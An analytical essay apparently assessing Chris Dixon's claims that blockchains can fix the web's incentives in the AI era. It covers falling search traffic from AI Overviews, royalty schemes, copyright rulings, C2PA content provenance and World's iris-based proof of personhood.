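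PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" in the study. The study does have limits. The researchers fetched the result pages again in April to see which had summaries, so some pages may have differed from what people saw in March. Searches that prompt a summary may also be ones that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. The difference in clicks persisted when the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search, but they didn't claim to have shown that the summaries caused it.

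In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI summaries from search results for a random share of them. They report in ProMarket that the summaries cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People who saw the summaries didn't rate their experience any higher than those who didn't, which is weak evidence against Dixon's assumption that direct answers are better for users.

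The damage to a single site can be much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews yet. English traffic fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so if the whole effect fell on them, they made about 13% fewer visits from search. Both percentages include searches for which Google showed no summary.

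Publishers' own numbers are worse, and small publishers have lost the most search traffic, proportionally. Over two years, visits from search fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, but by 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), based on data from the analytics company Chartbeat. Chatbots sent less than 1% of publishers' referrals, far too few to replace the lost visits. By the third quarter of 2026, search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views, down from 21% a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (2026).

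Yet the same publishers' total page views fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, according to Axios, which considered that normal for a year without a big election. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that more readers were coming directly, from other pages on the same site, or through private messages.

Broader measures look worse. Visits to the million most popular websites fell by 12.2% between 2022 and late 2026 while the number of internet users rose by 24%, so the average user made 29% fewer visits. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, lists apps and unusually heavy browsing during the pandemic as possible causes besides AI answers. Based on figures in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, American visits to top news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and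 August 2026, but visits had peaked that November, the month of a presidential election.

Dixon was therefore right that the covenant is breaking, at least between Google and the sites it indexes. The web is still far from having only four channels. But the new sites he worries about most can't ask readers to come directly, as a well-known newspaper can, because nobody has heard of them.

### Story Protocol and the 10% royalty

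Dixon wants creators to earn money when others reuse their work, whether or not anyone visits their site. His main example is Story Protocol, a blockchain for registering creative work, in which a16z has invested. An illustrator can register a drawing along with the terms for using it. The entry mirrors an ordinary legal agreement, so it relies on existing copyright law. Anyone who accepts the terms can use the drawing without negotiating.

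Dixon told George that only large companies can make such deals now, citing OpenAI's $100 million payment to Shutterstock, a stock image library. A small creator might instead let anyone remix a drawing in return for 10% of the revenue. He imagines strangers building a superhero universe this way, with one person inventing a character, another adding to it, and both earning money.

Suppose Ana draws a character, Ben puts it in a comic, and Chloe turns the comic into a cartoon. Ben and Chloe each earn $10,000 from sales, and each creator charges a 10% royalty on work based on theirs. Dixon doesn't specify whether Chloe owes money only to Ben or also to Ana, which considerably affects how much Ana earns.

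| Creator | Each remixer pays only the previous creator | Each remixer pays every earlier creator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (original character) | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| Ben (comic) | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Chloe (cartoon) | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Under the first rule, Chloe pays Ben $1,000, which brings his revenue to $11,000, and he pays Ana 10% of that, or $1,100. Under the second, Chloe pays Ben and Ana $1,000 each, Ben pays Ana another $1,000 from his own sales, and nobody owes a royalty on royalties. Ana receives more under the second rule, but the maker of the tenth remix in a row would owe 100% of the revenue to the ten people before them, so a long chain would need a cap or a falling rate.

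A smart contract can divide this money instantly and cheaply, provided the money reaches the blockchain. If Ben sells his comic through an ordinary bookshop, somebody has to report the sales honestly. The ledger also can't show whether Ana drew the character she registered or copied it from someone else.

### Why a registry can't make AI companies pay

The remix example works because Ben knows whose character he used. An AI model normally has no such record. During training, each work slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters, and millions of other works adjust the same ones, so when the model later draws a superhero, the result depends on all of them together. The clearest way to measure what Ana's drawing contributed would be to retrain the model without it and compare the results, but doing this for every work would be far too expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations,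 but these give only rough estimates of influence, which are an unreliable basis for setting payments.

An AI company could avoid the problem by paying into a common pool. But if a company with $10 billion in revenue put 10% of it into a pool divided equally among a billion works, each work would earn $1. Paying more for the most valuable works would require a way to identify them. Such a pool also doesn't need a blockchain, since music societies have long collected fees from radio stations and divided them among songwriters.

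A bigger problem is that an AI company can ignore Story. Dixon wrote in the op-ed on a16z crypto's site that blockchains give creators "the ability to decide how others, including AI systems, can use their work". A smart contract can enforce those decisions for assets it holds, such as tokens. But a crawler can copy a drawing from a public web page without using the blockchain, so the contract can't stop it. Ana would have to go to court, like anyone else. Her entry might help show when she claimed the work and on what terms, but the court would still have to decide whether the company needed her permission.

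Story could still be useful to people who want to cooperate, such as fans and small studios. The best test of its usefulness is how much they pay each other in royalties, not the price of a token.

### Karpf's objection to paying for everything

In his book, Dixon asks internet users to consider whether they are getting paid whenever they do something valuable. Karpf thinks paying people this way would turn everything into a job. He imagines a Marvel fan who owns tokens in the franchise and needs them to pay the rent. If the next series is bad, the fan loses income. Programmers who work for tokens instead of a salary face the same risk, because they can't pay their rent if the project fails. Karpf says Dixon, as a wealthy investor, doesn't see how frightening this would be to someone living paycheck to paycheck.

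The best answer in Dixon's interviews is that creative work already pays most people badly. He told Cowen that, as he recalled Spotify's figures, about 8,000 of its 8 million artists, or one in a thousand, earn more than $50,000 a year. He blames this on the share of revenue that middlemen keep. The thousand devoted fans he envisions for a creator would be customers and wouldn't need to speculate on anything.

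This is a good reply on behalf of musicians and illustrators, who are trying to earn a living from their work anyway. They could also take royalties in stablecoins to avoid swings in a token's price, though they would still risk a lack of demand for their work. The reply is much weaker for the Marvel fan. Karpf argues that some things are worth doing because nobody is paid for them, and a better payment system doesn't address that argument.

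### Licences, lawsuits and charges for crawlers

Some owners of large archives already get paid without a blockchain, though a cooking blog's archive is too small to bargain with. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (Oh) reports that the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled to $115 million since ChatGPT appeared, mostly from software for businesses, and that it also licenses its data to AI companies. Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in a recent quarter, against $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land. These deals support Dixon's complaint in one way, because the money goes to the companies and not to the volunteers who wrote the answers.

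American courts have given creators only partial help. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had shown too little harm to their book sales, but he warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. Neither case gives a website a right to payment for lost visitors. According to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026), publishers' lawsuits over AI Overviews have stalled, though Google is testing licences and payments with some publishers.

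Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, began testing a more direct method in July 2025. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price set by the site's owner and withhold the page unless the company agrees to pay. Unlike Story, this lets a small site refuse access before anyone copies its work. It doesn't help with pages that AI companies already have, and it can fail against crawlers that disguise themselves as human visitors. It also makes websites depend on another large company, which Dixon would presumably dislike.

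Blockchains might have a modest role in transferring payments to creators. Credit card fees are too high for payments of a fraction of a cent. But even the one-cent blockchain fees that Dixon praises would exceed such a payment, so crawler operators would have to pay for many page views at once.

Dixon told George that the answer "doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution", and that people first need to recognize that AI breaks the internet's incentives. He told Cowen that Congress, not the courts, will settle AI copyright. He thought the same was happening with crypto after four years of legal fights.

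Congress has solved a similar problem before. Since 1909, American law has let musicians record their own version of a published song without the songwriter's permission, as long as they pay a fee under government rules. A comparable law for AI training would bind the companies that ignore Story's licences. It would still require a record of whom to pay, which either a blockchain or a public registry could provide.

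## Proving what is real and who is human

Paying royalties on a picture requires knowing who made it, and AI makes it hard to tell whether a person made it or whether a person runs the account that posted it. Dixon thinks blockchains can help with both problems. In a December 2024 op-ed for Wired UK, republished by a16z crypto, he proposed that blockchains store a "unique digital fingerprint" of each photo, video or recording, and that people carry identities across the internet that distinguish them from bots. He had already described the first idea to Reed Albergotti in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto boss isn’t backing down* (2024). A news outlet such as Semafor would attest that a video was real, and a "community-owned database" would keep the audit trail.

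### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer called Lena takes a picture of a flooded street. A hash function turns the file into a short code called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit fingerprints, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible ones. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one pixel flips about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the fingerprint either, so Lena can publish the fingerprint while keeping the photo private.

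Next, her camera signs the fingerprint using a secret number called a private key. Nobody can produce the signature without that key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for. Lena then sends the fingerprint and signature to a blockchain, which records them at 14:05. A viewer can later recompute the photo's fingerprint, check the signature and look up the blockchain entry. If everything matches, this is exactly the file that the camera's key signed, and it existed by 14:05.

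| What happens | Does the fingerprint match an entry? | What the viewer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friend forwards Lena's file unchanged | yes | the camera's key signed this file, which existed by 14:05 |
| Someone edits a person out of the photo | no | this isn't the registered file |
| A messaging app compresses the photo | no | this isn't the registered file |
| A forger registers an AI picture of a flood | yes | the forger's file existed by the recorded time |
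| Someone uses a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen | yes | the camera took this picture |

Dixon wrote that any change to the content alters the fingerprint, which makes tampering easy to detect. But harmless changes alter it too. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that picture editors routinely crop photos and adjust their exposure without making them less true. Most files also have no entry, and a viewer can't conclude anything from that.

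The forged flood is a more serious problem, because a blockchain can't check whether a street was under water. A blockchain helps much more if somebody credible vouches for the picture, and Dixon allows for this when he mentions "attestations from trusted sources". But then the viewer mostly relies on Semafor's reputation, and Semafor could sign its own videos without a blockchain.

### Content Credentials

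Most of the industry has taken that route. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for labels called Content Credentials. A camera or program signs a list of statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI, and attaches it to the file. Programs that edit the file later can add their own statements, so a newspaper can crop Lena's photo and sign the new version with a note about the crop.

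Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone, some Nikon and Canon cameras, Adobe's editing programs and several image generators now have it too. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

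But the credentials often don't reach the viewer, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. An invisible watermark in the picture can help by carrying a reference number that links to a stored copy of the credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, considered 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and "soft" fingerprints, which still match after small changes. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those required an exact match with the signed file.

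The Microsoft study also shows how someone could use accurate labels to discredit a real photo. An enemy of Lena's could use an AI tool to erase a bird from her photo. The tool would correctly record that AI had modified the image, and a crude checker might then label the flood as fake.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws in the C2PA standard itself. It describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but an Adobe checker still showed the signature as valid while another approved checker showed it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers could also replace a file's timestamp, or change the location on a Pixel photo, without triggering a warning. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks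 in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

The law may solve the problem of lost credentials. Young and colleagues explain that from January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep credentials where technically feasible and show them to users. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold there must include an option to record them. These rules would help Lena's viewers more than a blockchain entry they have to look up themselves.

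### What a public ledger adds

A ledger's main advantage is a date that no single company can alter. If Lena registers her photo on Monday and a thief steals the camera maker's signing key on Friday, the entry shows that her signature came before the theft. The entry also remains after a certificate expires or the camera maker goes out of business. This would help with some of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found. It needn't cost much, because a service can combine thousands of fingerprints into one entry.

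A blockchain entry shows only that a photo existed by a certain time, so Lena could still register a photo of a ten-year-old flood as today's. A camera could rule this out by including the fingerprint of the latest entry in the data it signs. Nobody could have known that fingerprint before the entry existed, so the camera must have signed the photo afterward.

But Apple (2026) gets both limits on when a photo was taken from its own timestamp service. In September 2026, it announced the Apple Reference Image camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone collects a fresh timestamp about every 15 minutes on average and requests another after taking the photo. The sensor signs the pixels before any other software can touch them, and Apple's servers later turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory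 (2026) calls this the most reliable approach yet for showing that a photo captures reality. He adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks cover photos of a screen.

Apple has worked on securing the camera, which is the harder part of the problem and something a blockchain can't do. But developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the scheme's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, the sort of dependence that worries Dixon. An independent ledger could at least let people check Apple's dates.

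A permanent public record could also endanger some photographers. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) relays a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a filmmaker who wants to leak footage anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name when she installed it, and the credentials it adds could expose her. She could strip them from the file before sending it, but she couldn't delete them if they were also recorded on a blockchain. Apple puts the same signature on every reference image so that outsiders can't tell which phone took it.

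Provenance is therefore better at supporting real pictures than at catching fakes. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports that the C2PA provenance standard has come to be seen this way too, partly because of disinformation aimed at Ukraine's public broadcaster. Dixon's claim that blockchains "protect against deepfakes" is too strong, but a dated record would help an honest photographer accused of faking.

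### One person, one credential

Even a perfect record of Lena's photo wouldn't stop a forger from using a thousand AI accounts to claim the street was dry. Proof of personhood is meant to limit this. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer should give each person at most one credential, and the holder should be able to use it on many websites without anyone linking those visits, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. People could still lie, but lying on a large scale would be much harder. A government office could issue the credential without a blockchain or an eye scan.

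Dixon's example is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Dixon told George that his firm had invested in World, and suggested that its credentials could replace CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots and that people increasingly fail. Fortune (2025) noted that the threats World is supposed to counter include bots and deepfakes made with OpenAI's tools.

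To enrol, Lena visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs her eyes and converts the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, says the Orb then deletes its data and leaves an encrypted copy on her phone. The company splits the codes into fragments, and separate computers compare Lena's codes with everyone else's without any one computer having access to a whole code.

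This comparison has to be extremely accurate. If two strangers' codes matched by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer would have a 1.8% chance of a false match against 18 million existing users. Against a billion users, the chance would be 63%, so most newcomers would be turned away as duplicates. World built special iris-scanning hardware instead of using ordinary phone cameras because faces are less distinctive than irises.

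If Lena passes, her phone creates a secret number. In World's original design, a value derived from that number goes on a public list on a blockchain. When Tinder asks whether she is human, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that her secret matches an entry on the list without revealing which one. The phone also computes a code from the secret and Tinder's name. If she opens a second Tinder account, the phone produces the same code, so Tinder can refuse the account. A ticket seller would get a different code, and the two companies couldn't use the codes to discover that they share a customer.

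### World's numbers and its regulators

World had signed up about 17.9 million people by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The total is less than 2% of its original goal of a billion people. Its app had nearly 40 million users in February by Biometric Update's count, but most of them hadn't had their eyes scanned. In June the company laid off staff, and InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that its heads of information security and of legal and privacy matters had recently left.

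World has had more success with businesses. Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have adopted its checks for some purposes. These deals matter more than the sign-ups, because a credential is useless until websites check for it.

Regulators have been much less welcoming. Spain ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong did the same that May after finding the scans unnecessary and excessive. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which handles World's case for the European Union, ordered it to provide a proper way to delete iris data. In January 2025 Brazil banned payment for scans because World's offer of tokens could compromise consent, especially among poor people. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there. In October Colombia and the Philippines told it to stop, and in November Thailand ordered it to delete the iris data of 1.2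 million people.

The payments are especially awkward for Dixon, who likes tokens because they attract the first users to a network that isn't useful yet. Here they may have attracted people who wanted the money and had little interest in the credential, and those people have the most reason to sell it.

### Rented identities and AI agents

In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested reducing this danger by letting people enrol again and cancel their old credential. This should make outright sales less attractive, because a buyer would know that the seller could take the credential back at any time. But it would require an Orb within easy reach of almost everyone, and it wouldn't stop rentals, since somebody who earns $5 a month from a credential has no reason to cancel it. World can also ask for a selfie and compare it with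 the picture from the Orb, which should stop a thief but not a seller who is willing to pose.

AI agents create a similar problem even without fraud. If Lena lets an AI assistant post on her behalf, her credential is genuine, but no human wrote the posts. World has accepted that this will happen. According to Axios, it is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to show that a real person approved certain actions by an AI system. In a 2026 letter, the World Foundation also asked American regulators to distinguish between proving who a customer is and proving that a human is present.

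The credential would still be useful, because a website could limit each person to one agent or 50 posts a day, and a spammer would need another person for each extra allowance. But Dixon promised that people would know whether they were dealing with a bot, and they can't know that from a credential that Lena can lend to her AI assistant.

### Privacy, exclusion and the maker of the Orb

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warns that a worldwide iris system could help authoritarian governments track people, and that spies could acquire World IDs from unsuspecting users. Splitting each iris code into fragments held by different organizations is a credible way to reduce the risk of theft, though users have to trust those organizations not to combine the fragments.

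Better cryptography can't remove the risk of coercion. Buterin argued in a 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, that a government or employer could make people reveal their secret, which would expose all their accounts. Today a dissident can keep a second account that nobody knows about, but she would lose that protection if every website allowed only one account per person.

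Others would have no credential at all. Dixon told George in 2025 that World had begun to accept passports as well as eye scans. But EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that World's full "Proof of Human" still required an Orb in October 2026, and most people don't live near one. Passports wouldn't fully replace eye scans, since many people have no passport and some have two.

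Buterin's most important objection is that users can't easily confirm that an Orb has no back door. A dishonest manufacturer could use one to create as many fake people as it liked. They would look like everyone else on the blockchain, and the zero-knowledge proofs would hide which accounts they controlled. Tools for Humanity replies that much of the Orb's design is open source. That helps, but outsiders would still have to check that the Orbs in use match the published design.

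This is a hard objection for Dixon to answer, because he wants networks whose owners can't act against their users. One company largely controls who gets onto World's list, even though the list may sit on a blockchain that nobody can alter alone. If most websites required a World ID, the company would have more power over ordinary people than Facebook does, since losing the credential could shut them out of many services at once.

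Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. With ten issuers, a person could hold up to ten credentials, still far fewer than the thousand accounts a forger can run today. Some issuers could be governments. European law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which could in principle support similar proofs. Competing issuers could publish their lists on a shared blockchain, where none of them could secretly change an entry. This is a smaller role for blockchains than Dixon has in mind, but it would fit his principles better than World does.
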